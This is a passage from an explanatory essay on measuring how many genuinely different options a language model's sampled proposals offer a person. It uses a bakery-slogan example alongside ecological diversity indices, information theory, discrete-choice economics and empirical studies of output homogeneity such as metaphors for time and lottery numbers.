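Nguyen and colleagues recommend the Leinster-Cobbold measure as the default. They think the Vendi Score is preferable only when the items make sense as mixtures of more basic elements, or when the data describe a quantum system. They also point out that the Vendi Score takes much longer to compute on large collections, which doesn't matter for a menu of eight, and that it needs a similarity table without negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarities always meet this requirement, but ratings from a person or a language model may not. Some of the team also wrote the Leinster-Cobbold software that the study used, though the proof and the examples don't depend on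 that.

The slogans that vary in tone and message fit the exception for mixtures, since each one combines a tone with a message. This suggests that the Leinster-Cobbold number is safer when a chooser cares about only one feature, such as the message, because near-duplicates inflate it less. The Vendi Score seems better when she weighs several features that can vary separately, because the Leinster-Cobbold number can then undercount the real options. Near-duplicates inflate the Vendi Score less at order 2, which gives 2.45 instead of 3.27 for the bakery menu and still separates the two menus of four, at 2.67 against 2.

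### Where the similarities come from

Both methods take the similarity table as given, and the made-up values of 0.9 and 0.1 separate the messages more clearly than embeddings do. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt that express different ideas typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. If the bakery table had 0.7 instead of 0.1 between messages, the order-1 Leinster-Cobbold number would fall from 2.21 to 1.24 and the Vendi Score from 3.27 to 2.21. By the Leinster-Cobbold number, the baker would seem to have barely more than one option, even though the slogans and her rule for sorting them hadn't changed.

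The usual fix is to rescale the similarities. Leinster and Cobbold describe two ways to turn a distance d into a similarity. One is e^(−ud), where a larger u makes items less similar. The other decreases linearly with distance, reaching 0 at a chosen maximum distance and staying there. If the baker takes 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance and sets the maximum at 0.3, pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.7 get a new similarity of 0, and pairs at 0.9 get 0.67. The Leinster-Cobbold number then rises from 1.24 to 3.13.

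Nguyen and colleagues tested a setting like u across many orders of magnitude. Both methods give a count of one option at one extreme, where all similarities approach 1, and a count equal to the number of items at the other, where similarities approach 0. They advise checking whether a result lies near either extreme and, if so, finding the range of settings where it changes and picking a value near the middle. They found no rule that predicts the best value. For a menu, a hand-sorted sample is a better guide, because the chooser can adjust the scaling until similarity is near 0 for pairs she calls different and near 1 for pairs she calls the same.

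Even with the same scaling, two embedding models will produce different tables. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore compares systems only under one embedding model. Rankings may depend less on the embedding model than the numbers do. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used five embedding models to score several ways of generating ideas, and the same method had the highest Vendi Score under all five.

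There is some evidence that these scores match human judgments of diversity. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Vendi Score rankings of sets of proposals by diversity agreed with the majority of human judges 87 percent of the time, more often than the other automatic measures tested. Agreement between two automatic measures is much weaker evidence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports both a Vendi Score and an average cosine distance, and warns that the two should agree because both are calculated from the same table of similarities.

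*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, comparing 21 measures that work on embeddings. It checked whether each measure moved in the right direction across series of datasets in which only one thing changed at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others on all three. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best overall. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not carry over to a set of eight proposals. A measure can also move in the right direction without giving a believable number of options.

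### What a small sample can show

Leinster and Cobbold assume a complete census, in which someone has counted every animal. A menu meets that assumption because the baker can only choose from the eight slogans in front of her, so 2.13 is the exact effective number of options on her menu.

The number of different options in eight draws is a poor estimate of how many the model could offer. Eight draws can't show more than eight options, and they usually show fewer than the model has. If a model were equally likely to produce any of eight messages, eight draws would contain only 5.25 different messages on average, because some would repeat and others wouldn't appear. Seeing only five messages is therefore no reason to think that the model favors any of them.

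Small samples nearly always understate diversity because they miss rare messages and make common ones look more common than they are. The classical correction, which *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) traces to statisticians in the 1950s, estimates that the entropy of n draws from r possible kinds is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) in natural logarithms. For three messages and eight draws, that is 0.125. The formula is meant for large samples, and an exact calculation with the bakery shares gives a slightly larger shortfall of 0.146. A model with a true order-1 number of 2.46 would therefore appear to have about 2.1 in a typical menu of eight.

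The order 2 number is easy to correct. The sum of squared shares counts every slogan as matching itself, which gives no information about the model. Without those self-matches, 11 of the 28 pairs of slogans on the bakery menu have the same message, so the corrected number is 28/11, or 2.55. This is a better estimate of the model's effective number of options than 2.13, which describes the menu, although any estimate from eight slogans is rough.

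The lottery is a case where the true answer is known. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six AI systems for six different random numbers from 1 to 49, calling each system 200 times and using four wordings of the request. He computed the order-2 effective number for the 49 possible numbers, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. A source that uses all 49 numbers equally scores 49, and one that always returns the same six numbers scores 6.

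He also scored two summers of real draws from the Polish Lotto. The 26 draws from 1999 scored 41.1 and the 39 draws from 2026 scored 41.4. In simulations of a fair lottery, the median score was 38.5 for 26 draws and 41.5 for 39, so the real draws were about as varied as expected. Scores about eight below the total count of numbers in the lottery therefore don't show that the machine neglects any of them.

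The six AI systems scored far below their baseline, between 9.9 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 18.0 (Grok 4.5) on 188 to 200 valid tickets each. Żatuchin simulated 20,000 sets of fair tickets for each sample size. Every set scored higher than all six systems, and 95 percent scored above 46.6. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 8 different tickets in 200 answers, and about half of its answers were the same ticket.

Pooling the four wordings made some systems look more varied than they were on any single wording. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 12.4 overall but 6.2 on one wording, close to the minimum of 6. Grok 4.5 scored 23.1 on the plainest wording and 7.4 when the prompt used the word "lottery", with 50 tickets in both cases. Żatuchin did not check whether the providers were returning stored answers to repeated requests, which would also produce low scores. He runs a company that sells measurements of how brands appear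 in AI answers, but he has published the raw answers and the code.

### How many samples the Vendi Score needs

The same bias affects the Vendi Score. Farnia and colleagues proved that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the number of independent samples grows. So a model that supplied 100 texts tends to score higher than an identical model that supplied 20.

Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, studied how quickly the score levels off as samples are added. With cosine similarity, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to the length of the embeddings. In their test on photographs from ImageNet, each embedding had 768 numbers and the score had nearly settled by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity, which falls off with distance along a bell curve and whose number of directions isn't limited by the embedding length,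 the score was still climbing steadily at 20,000. Beyond that size, computing the eigenvalues takes too much computation for ordinary machines.

They offer two remedies. One is a truncated score, which keeps only the largest eigenvalues and spreads the remainder evenly over them. The other is a score of order 2 or higher. Ospanov and Farnia proved that scores of these orders converge for any similarity function, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of samples. Neither remedy helps with a menu of eight, whose order-1 score would need thousands more samples to converge, though that score still fairly describes the eight texts.

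### Comparing with a baseline of the same size

When two sets differ in size, the fair way to compare them is to draw random subsets of the smaller size from the larger set, score each one and average the scores. Ecologists call this rarefaction. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) did this 200 times for each phase of long conversations between language models, so that every phase contributed the same amount of text. The Vendi Score, as a fraction of its maximum, fell from 0.716 early in the conversations to 0.696 late in them. Without equal sample sizes, a difference that small could easily have come from one phase having more text.

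A single set needs a simulated baseline instead, and the steps for the baker are the same as in the lottery study.

1. Decide what an unbiased source would look like, for example one that picks evenly from a list of eight messages.
2. Have a program draw eight messages from that source and compute the same effective number, at the same order, as for the real menu.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and see how often the simulated menus score as low as the real one.

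If a source has eight equally likely messages, only 0.4 percent of simulated menus are at least as concentrated as the baker's, with an order-2 number of 2.13 or less. She can be fairly confident that her model doesn't choose evenly among eight messages. But if the source has three equally likely messages, 30 percent of simulated menus are that concentrated. She would need more draws to tell whether the model favors freshness over the other two messages or the menu was this concentrated by chance.

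The score also needs a margin of error. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an order-2 Vendi Score of 12.0 for a set of 73 websites, with a 95 percent interval from 9.1 to 15.0 computed by leaving out one site at a time. It rejects the bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data with replacement, because most resamples contain some sites twice and those exact copies lower the score. It also sorts the sites into six types, counts each leftover site as its own type, and gets an order-2 number of 6.0. The two figures differ by a factor of two for the same websites, far more than either interval would suggest, so a report of an effective number should state the method and the order along with the number of samples.

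## Converting the count into selection by the person

The effective numbers in the previous section describe a random draw. Leinster and Cobbold explain entropy as the surprise an ecologist should expect from one randomly chosen animal, which is high when many species are about equally common. The baker instead reads the eight slogans and takes one she likes, so the shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8 describe the model's output but not her choice. She can pick the slogan about price even though it is only one of eight.

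### How much of a pick comes from the preference

The person's contribution is the pick's total uncertainty minus whatever uncertainty remains once the preference is known. Information theorists call this the mutual information between preference and pick and, with H for entropy, write it as

H(pick) − H(pick | preference)

Suppose the baker is equally likely to want each of the three messages and picks at random among the slogans that carry the one she wants. Her message has an entropy of log2 3, or 1.58 bits. The random pick adds log2 5, or 2.32 bits, if she wants one of the five freshness slogans, 1 bit if she wants one of the two family slogans, and nothing if she wants the third message, which has only one slogan. The average is 1.11 bits, so H(pick) is 2.69 bits. An observer who knows which message she wants is still uncertain about her pick by those 1.11 bits. Subtracting them from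 H(pick) leaves 1.58 bits, so choosing among the five freshness slogans adds only noise.

| The baker | H(pick) | H(pick given preference) | Bits she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to want each message | 2.69 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Wants freshness with probability 0.8, family 0.1, price 0.1 | 2.88 | 1.96 | 0.92 |
| Clicks at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cares about phrasing too, and is equally likely to want each slogan | 3 | 0 | 3 |

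The pick is harder to predict in the second row than in the first, but the baker decides less. She usually wants freshness, which an observer could have guessed, and then picks at random among five slogans. Nobody could have guessed that random pick, but it has nothing to do with what she wants. She contributes 0.92 bits, equivalent to a free choice among 1.89 equally likely options.

Leaving out the second term has caused problems in robotics. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn what a person wants by showing several possible motions and asking which is best. Volume removal, a popular method at the time, favored questions whose answers were hard to predict, whether because the robot didn't know the person's preference or because the person was indifferent. They proved that the best possible question under this method is a set of identical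 motions, because the answer is completely unpredictable, even though it gives the robot no information. Under mutual information, the same question scores zero, the lowest possible.

Near-copies cause a milder form of the same problem. In one of their examples, a robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the speeds the robot is considering, which is a full bit of information, but a person can't tell the two motions apart.

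Mutual information also shows how little information a pick contributes relative to the text it selects. Xie and colleagues calculate the share of a text's information that comes from what a person types, and the same calculation also works for a pick. The denominator is the text's self-information, the base-2 logarithm of 1 over the text's probability. If the model had a one in a million chance of writing a particular slogan, the slogan's self-information is about 20 bits, and a pick worth 1.58 bits accounts for about 8 percent of it.

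### Estimating the bits from repeated picks

A single pick isn't enough to tell whether a person chose by preference or clicked arbitrarily. One way to find out is to have a group of people each choose twice from the same menu of slogans, reordered the second time. If the two picks are connected only through the preference, the mutual information between them is a lower bound on how much information a person contributes to a pick, because it can't exceed the mutual information between the preference and either pick.

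For example, suppose a group of bakers picks the three messages equally often, and in a second round 90 percent of them choose the same message, with the rest split evenly between the other two. The two picks then share 1.02 bits, so a baker's preference accounts for at least 1.02 of the possible 1.58 bits. Bakers who remember their first pick and repeat it for consistency would inflate this figure, so some time should pass between the two rounds.

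### What happens when the model adds copies

Suppose the model writes ten more slogans about freshness, so that 15 of the 18 slogans are about it. The entropy of the message shares falls from 1.30 to 0.80 bits, and the order-1 effective number falls from 2.46 to 1.74. The baker can still choose any of the three messages, so if she is equally likely to want each one, her choice still contributes 1.58 bits of selection.

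In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster gives an example of why the two kinds of measure produce different counts. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99 percent of all great apes are humans, so he suggests that for global ecology there is effectively one species. That is reasonable at that scale, but a zoo visitor who can ask to see any great ape has eight options, however rare seven of them are.

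The useful count for a chooser is therefore the order-0 number, which is the number of groups on the menu. It is three both before and after the model adds the copies. This works if the slogans fall into clear groups, but if similarity is a matter of degree, adding copies can change the order-0 number. With the made-up similarities from the previous section (0.9 for slogans with the same message and 0.1 for the rest), the ten extra slogans lower the order-0 Leinster-Cobbold number from 2.41 to 2.02.

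The remedy is to ignore how often the model wrote each slogan and find the weighting that makes the menu as diverse as possible. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, proved that at least one set of shares maximizes the Leinster-Cobbold number at every order q from 0 to infinity, and that the maximum is the same at every order. They call this value the maximum diversity of the similarity table. Their theorem applies to any symmetric table that has no negative entries and in which every item has a positive similarity to itself.

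The bakery menu has a maximum diversity of 2.60, reached when the five freshness slogans together have a 35 percent share, the two family slogans together 34 percent and the price slogan 32 percent, or about one third each. After the model adds ten more freshness slogans, the maximum is 2.61. It rises slightly because the new slogans are not quite identical to the old ones. Exact copies would leave it at 2.60.

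Leinster and Meckes also show how to compute the maximum. For each nonempty subset of the proposals, a program looks for nonnegative weights that give every proposal in the subset an ordinariness of exactly 1. If such weights exist, their sum is a candidate, and the largest candidate over all subsets is the maximum diversity. Eight proposals have only 255 such subsets. The number roughly doubles with each added proposal, but the search took only a few seconds on a laptop for 25 species.

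The best weighting can give some items no weight at all. Leinster and Meckes imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. An eleventh pine species would make the forest even more dominated by pine, so diversity should be higher without it. Giving a species no weight seems odd for conservation, but zero weights make sense for a menu, because the baker could drop a slogan with zero weight without losing any variety.

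The theorem fails if the table isn't symmetric. In an example with two species, where the first resembles the second but not vice versa, the maximum is 2 at order 0, 1.6 at order 2 and 1.5 at order infinity. Tables of proposals can easily be asymmetric, because a one-way entailment check gives different answers in the two directions, and a language model may rate the similarity of A to B differently from that of B to A. The simplest fix is to average the two ratings before computing anything.

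### The menu as a channel

The information that gets through a communication channel depends on how often the sender uses each symbol, so engineers define the channel's capacity as the largest mutual information between input and output that any distribution of inputs can produce. A menu is a channel whose input is the person's preference and whose output is their pick. If the baker never misreads a slogan, a menu with three messages has a capacity of log2 3, or 1.58 bits, and she reaches it when she is equally likely to want each message. If she nearly always wants freshness, her picks carry only 0.92 bits.

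Engineers also ask how many different symbols a communication line can carry with no risk of confusion. They draw a graph linking any two symbols that a receiver might confuse. For a single use of the line, the answer is the size of the largest set of symbols with no links among them. Leinster and Meckes proved that maximum diversity equals this number when every similarity is either 0 or 1.

The result is useful when slogans don't sort neatly into groups. Suppose the baker has only three slogans, "Baked fresh every morning", "Fresh bread from our family" and "A family bakery since 1962". The middle slogan resembles both of the others, which don't resemble each other. The largest set in which no two slogans resemble each other contains the first and last, so the maximum diversity is 2 and the middle slogan gets no weight. Sorting the slogans into groups would require an arbitrary choice about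 where to put the middle one.

The link with capacity is exact only when every similarity is 0 or 1 and the chooser makes no mistakes. With graded similarities, the base-2 logarithm of the maximum diversity (1.38 bits for the bakery menu) is a sensible index of how much selection the menu allows. But Leinster and Meckes didn't prove anything about how people choose, so the index isn't a limit on anyone's picks.

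### The red-bus, blue-bus problem

Economists who predict choices had to deal with near-identical options decades before people sampled proposals from language models. Their standard tool was a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option has a weight, and the chance that a person picks it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. The odds between two options therefore stay the same when a third becomes available.

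*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives an example where Luce's rule goes wrong. People who choose between a bicycle and a pony pick each half the time. A seller then adds a second bicycle that differs only in color. Luce's rule predicts that each option will now be chosen a third of the time, so the pony's share drops from a half to a third. Intuitively, the pony should keep its half and the two bicycles should get a quarter each. McFadden credits the objection to Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. Most economists know it as the red-bus, blue-bus problem because the usual version has a car or a train competing with two buses of different colors.

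McFadden attributes choices to two kinds of variation. People differ in lasting tastes, such as whether they like animals or machines, and they also have small, passing reactions to particular objects. Tastes decide between the pony and the bicycles. Someone who prefers the pony to the first bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the second, because both bicycles appeal to the same tastes. Only passing reactions decide between the two bicycles, and the same is true of the baker's choice among five fresh-bread slogans.

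One repair is the nested logit model, which groups similar options into a nest. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* uses the example of a choice between a car and two equally fast buses. The share of people who take a bus is 2^r/(1 + 2^r), where r runs from 0, if the buses are interchangeable, to 1, if they are as different from each other as from the car. The share is one half at r = 0 and two thirds at r = 1. In effect the two buses count as 2^r options, which is another way to count the real options in a group of similar ones. By the same formula, five equally attractive fresh-bread slogans would count as 5^r options, or about 2.24 if r were 0.5.

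Luce's rule may be roughly right for a tired person who judges each proposal separately and makes mistakes, although it is wrong about bicycles. Suppose the baker gives a weight of 9 to every slogan with the message she wants and 1 to every other slogan. On a menu with one slogan per message, she gets the right message 82 percent of the time and decides 0.72 bits. On the actual menu of eight, she decides only 0.59 bits. If she wants the slogan about price, she picks it only 56 percent of the time, because she might pick any of the seven others by mistake. So the claim that copies do no harm depends on the chooser recognizing them as copies.

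Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who doesn't know at first how good each option is and must spend attention to find out. The attention required is proportional to the mutual information between the options' values and the final choice, which they interpret as roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the person would need to ask. They prove that a person who allocates attention optimally ignores duplicates. A traveler who knows that a red bus and a blue bus are equally fast has no reason to look up both, and adding the second bus doesn't make the traveler less likely to choose the train.

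This holds only if the person knows about the duplicates in advance. The baker doesn't know that the fifth slogan is another one about freshness until she has read it, so she spends time reading duplicates even if they don't affect her choice. If the slogans were already sorted by message, she would be in the traveler's position.

In their model, adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The new option may give the person a reason to look more closely at the others, and a closer look may favor one she would otherwise have passed over. Adding an option cannot have this effect in models of the kind McFadden surveys, in which each option's appeal is fixed or varies at random.

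### From bits to value gained

Bits measure how much a person decides, but not how much better the result is. To measure that, we need to know how much the proposals differ in value to that person.

Suppose the values of the proposals follow a normal distribution. If a person picks the best of several independent proposals, the expected gain over taking one at random is 0.56 standard deviations for two proposals, 0.85 for three and 1.42 for eight.

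Proposals from one model in answer to one request are rarely independent. If the model misunderstood what the bakery sells, all eight slogans will be poor. Suppose the values of every pair of proposals have the same correlation, rho, between 0 and 1. Each value is then the sum of a part that all the proposals share, with variance rho, and an individual part, with variance 1 − rho. The shared part is the same whichever proposal the person picks, so the gain from choosing comes only from the individual parts. Their standard deviation is √(1 − rho), so the expected gain is the gain for independent proposals multiplied by √(1 − rho).

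| Proposals | Ceiling in bits | Gain if independent | Gain at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

At a correlation of 0.8, choosing the best of eight proposals gains 0.64 standard deviations, only a little more than choosing the better of two independent ones. Matching the gain from eight independent proposals would take about a thousand at that correlation. If the standard deviation were ten customers a week, the baker would gain six customers a week by choosing the best of her eight slogans instead of taking the first, compared with fourteen if the slogans were independent.

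Errors of judgment increase the loss. If the baker misjudges each slogan by an independent error with a variance of 0.2, her expected gain from eight independent slogans falls by 9 percent, from 1.42 to 1.30. If the slogans have a correlation of 0.8, it falls by 29 percent, from 0.64 to 0.45, because the real differences between them are no larger than her errors.

The correlation, rho, is between the proposals' values, and cosine similarity is no substitute for it. Two slogans can have nearly the same wording but very different effects, for example if one contains an unfortunate pun. To estimate rho, someone can rate the proposals on menus for many different requests and calculate the share of the total variance in ratings that lies between menus.

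The formula is also accurate only if every pair has about the same correlation. Suppose slogans with the same message have exactly the same value and the three messages have independent values. The bakery menu is then worth the best of three independent proposals, or 0.85. The average correlation over its 28 pairs is 0.39, and the formula would then give 1.11, which is much too high. If the proposals form clusters, it is better to count the clusters or simulate the menu than to use the average correlation.

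### Does a longer menu give more freedom?

Philosophers and economists have had a similar argument about freedom. It seems plausible that people are freer if they have more options, but it isn't obvious how to compare two sets of options without asking which set contains the better option.

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for any ranking of sets by freedom of choice. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other. They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of options.

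The third condition is the one critics reject. Suppose one menu contains only "Baked fresh every morning" and another contains only "Good bread for less." By the first condition, they offer equal freedom. If we add "Today's bread, baked today" to both menus, the third condition requires them to remain equal, even though the first now has two slogans about freshness and the second has a real choice between freshness and price. The usual example in this literature compares a traveler who has two cars of different colors with one who has a car and a train.

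Several later proposals replace the count with a measure of diversity. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu themselves suggested sorting the options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another, and counting the groups. For the bakery menu this gives three, the same as the maximum diversity when every similarity is 0 or 1. The two methods can disagree when similarity doesn't sort the options into separate groups. If five options form a ring in which each resembles only its two neighbors, the smallest number of groups is three, but the largest set in which no two options are similar has two members.

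Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe took another approach in 2002. They list the features that options can have, give each a weight, and add up the weights of all the features that at least one option in the set has. A copy adds nothing, because the set already has its features. The hard part is then choosing the features. The previous section compared two menus of slogans. The first had a plain and a funny slogan for each of two messages, freshness and the family. The second had only plain slogans about freshness and funny ones about the family. Both menus have the features "plain", "funny", "fresh" and "family", so a list of single features ranks them equally. To show that the first menu offers more, the list has to include combinations such as "funny and about freshness", which only the first menu has.

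Amartya Sen objected instead that a count ignores how good the options are, so a choice among three terrible options would offer as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. Measures of diversity have the same problem. One answer, from Pattanaik and Xu in 1998, is to count only the options that some reasonable person might consider the best available. A slogan with the bakery's name misspelled would then add nothing to the count. David Kreps had gone further in 1979, in work on people who don't yet know what they will want. He valued a set by how good its best option would be, averaged over the tastes the person might turn out to have. This is much the same calculation as the expected best of k proposals, except that the uncertainty is about tastes rather than quality.

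The debate never settled on a single measure, and I doubt one is needed for menus of proposals.

A baker who wants to know how much of a slogan she decided needs a different measure from a baker who wants more customers.

### When bits and value disagree

A pick can greatly improve the result and still contain almost no information. Suppose seven of the eight slogans name the wrong town. Every baker would take the eighth, and a program that checks town names could make the same choice. An observer could therefore predict the pick, so the baker's choice supplies close to zero bits. She still gets a much better slogan than a random draw would probably have given her.

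Highly correlated proposals are the opposite case. If all pairs are equally correlated and the chooser never errs, each of eight proposals is equally likely to be the best, and the values determine which one she picks. She therefore decides the full 3 bits at any correlation below 1, even if the differences are tiny, but her gain shrinks steadily toward zero as the correlation rises.

People don't study tiny differences so closely, and Matějka and McKay's model gives an idea of how much effort they would make. Suppose one of two slogans is better by 1 unit of value, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the cost of attention in their formula is 0.5. The baker then picks the better slogan 88 percent of the time and decides 0.47 bits. If the difference is only 0.1 units, she picks the better one 55 percent of the time and decides 0.007 bits. When attention is limited in this way,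 people tend to decide fewer bits as the difference in value shrinks.

The bits and the gain don't measure the average quality of the menu. The expected value of the best proposal is the average value plus the gain, so a more varied menu can be better even if its typical proposal is worse. With eight proposals, going from a correlation of 0.8 to independence raises the gain by 0.79 standard deviations, so the baker benefits as long as the average slogan gets worse by less than that.

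The two views also lead to different advice about menu length. Every doubling of the menu raises the ceiling by one bit, but each doubling adds less value than the one before. At a correlation of 0.8, going from 8 slogans to 16 adds 0.15 standard deviations, or one or two customers a week in the earlier example, and requires the person to read eight more slogans.

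## How many different options current models supply

The bakery slogans are invented, but several research teams have sent real models the same request many times and measured how much the answers differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using requests people had typed into a chatbot. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where Jiang is a doctoral student.

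Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to select requests with many acceptable answers from 37,426 short English requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of the 26,070 selected, about 58 percent asked for creative content and 15 percent for brainstorming, and a request could count as both. They then chose 100 requests for testing and had three people rate how many different reasonable answers each one allowed. About half of the ratings were ten or more, so a set of eight proposals could often contain eight different options.

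Each of 25 models answered the 100 requests 50 times, at a temperature of 1. Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between every pair of a model's answers to the same request. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and above 0.9 in 44 percent. The models' answers were only slightly more varied for requests with more reasonable answers. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

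These averages don't show how many options a person would have. Two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an average of 0.8 could come from slight rewordings of a single idea or from one dominant idea plus a minority of different ones. A person choosing by idea would have no choice in the first case and a few options in the second. To tell these cases apart, someone has to sort the answers by idea.

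### Metaphors for time

Jiang and colleagues' main illustration uses the request "Write a metaphor about time". They placed 1,250 answers, 50 from each model, on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings and described two clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues sent the same request 50 times to each of 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5 then labeled what each answer compared time to, and did the same for 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 open-weight models.

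| Time is compared to | 750 answers from 15 models | The 617 of these with a single metaphor | 2,150 answers from 43 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Effective number of images | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

One answer can contain several images, so the shares in the first column add up to more than 100 percent. Those in the last column would too if the table included the rarer images. In all three columns, the river is far ahead of every other image, while the weaver is one of many minor images and doesn't rank second in the shared answers.

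The map probably gave the wrong impression because it left out most of the variation. Two dimensions capture only 18 or 19 percent of the variation in the 2,150 shared answers. Jiang and colleagues mapped a slightly different set, which included answers from closed models such as GPT-4o, so this is a close check of their claim but not an exact repeat.

### Answers that are already menus

The effective numbers in the table differ mainly because some models answer with a list. Of the 750 answers, 617 gave one metaphor and 132 offered several, nearly always with an introduction such as "here are a few metaphors". Five of the 15 models wrote all the lists. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a list in 86 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's five models never did. Claude Fable 5 used 37 images, 26 of them only in lists.

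Schaeffer and colleagues got an effective number of 6.23 by counting every image in every answer. Their figures give about 2.6 if we count only the first image in each list, and 1.86 if we leave out the lists. The effective number for the shared answers depends even more on how lists are counted. QwQ-32B-Preview responded with long brainstorming lists, and its 50 answers account for 37 percent of all the images counted. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05.

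The number of real options depends on what the person sees. If someone sees eight answers drawn at random from the 617 with a single metaphor, the set contains 2.05 different images on average, and 27 percent of such sets contain only rivers. If the person is equally likely to want each image in the set, their choice carries about 0.9 bits of information on average, compared with 3 bits if all eight images were different.

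This estimate is probably too high for someone who uses only one model, because the 617 answers come from 15 models and a mixture is at least as varied as its members are on average. It also counts only the choice of image, so eight lines about rivers could offer much more choice than it suggests to a poet who cares about how a line sounds.

A list can offer more different options than eight separate answers do. The 132 lists average 4.6 different images each, so someone picking from one list can decide up to about 2.2 bits. However, the lists and the single metaphors came mostly from different models, so this comparison doesn't show that any particular model would be more varied if it wrote lists.

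### What the two teams agree on

Both teams agree that the answers are heavily concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the river dominates, and they found the same high similarity in their own data that Jiang and colleagues reported. Two answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.805 across 15 models and 12 topics.

They disagree about whether the answers form two clusters, which affects whether extra draws can produce new options. An effective number near 2 can mean two equally common images, or one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones. If the river and the weaver were the only images and equally common, a menu of eight would contain both 99 percent of the time, and extra draws would never produce a third image. In the real data, many menus contain only rivers, but the pickpocket and the sculptor occasionally appear.

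Schaeffer and colleagues therefore argue that a better request could bring out alternatives that the models already produce. Jiang and colleagues had concluded that developers need to change how they train models, partly because a sampling method meant to increase variety left most of the repetition in place. The long tail weakens that conclusion, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether every model has such a tail, and in their data it comes mostly from the five models that write lists.

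Neither study compares the models with people who answered the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus. People might also choose it most of the time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. We need a human comparison to judge whether AI writing will make human culture narrower, the larger worry behind *Artificial Hivemind*. But a person given eight proposals that all use the river has only one image to choose from, whether or not people would have written the same thing.

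### Distinct answers out of ten

NoveltyBench includes some human answers, though to different requests. Zhang and colleagues gave 20 models 1,100 requests, 100 they had written themselves and 1,000 from WildChat. Their own requests included rolling an imaginary die, naming a capital city in Africa, telling a riddle and recommending a car. Each model answered every request ten times at temperature 1, and the team's classifier counted the distinct answers.

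The table shows seven of the 20 models. The utility score combines variety with quality by giving each new answer a quality rating from 1 to 10 and each repeat zero. Later answers count for less because the formula assumes a user has a 20 percent chance of stopping after each one.

| Model | Developer | Distinct answers out of 10 | Base-2 logarithm (bits) | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
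| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 6.74 | 2.75 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 5.66 | 2.50 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.20 | 1.68 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 3.03 | 1.60 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.88 | 1.53 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google | 2.25 | 1.17 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.76 | 0.82 | 2.36 |

Ten entirely different answers would allow 3.32 bits of choice, and a person picking from ten GPT-4o answers has less than half of that. Even that is an upper limit, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. For example, a model that gives one distinct answer to half of its requests and five to the other half averages three, which converts to 1.58 bits, but its users get at most 1.16 bits of choice on average.

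The conversion also assumes that the person is equally likely to want each distinct answer. That is too generous, but people's tastes do vary. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, and the raters often disagreed about which was better, so an observer would often struggle to guess what a particular person will pick.

The counts may also be too low, especially at the top of the table, because the classifier ignores tone and tends to undercount varied sets.

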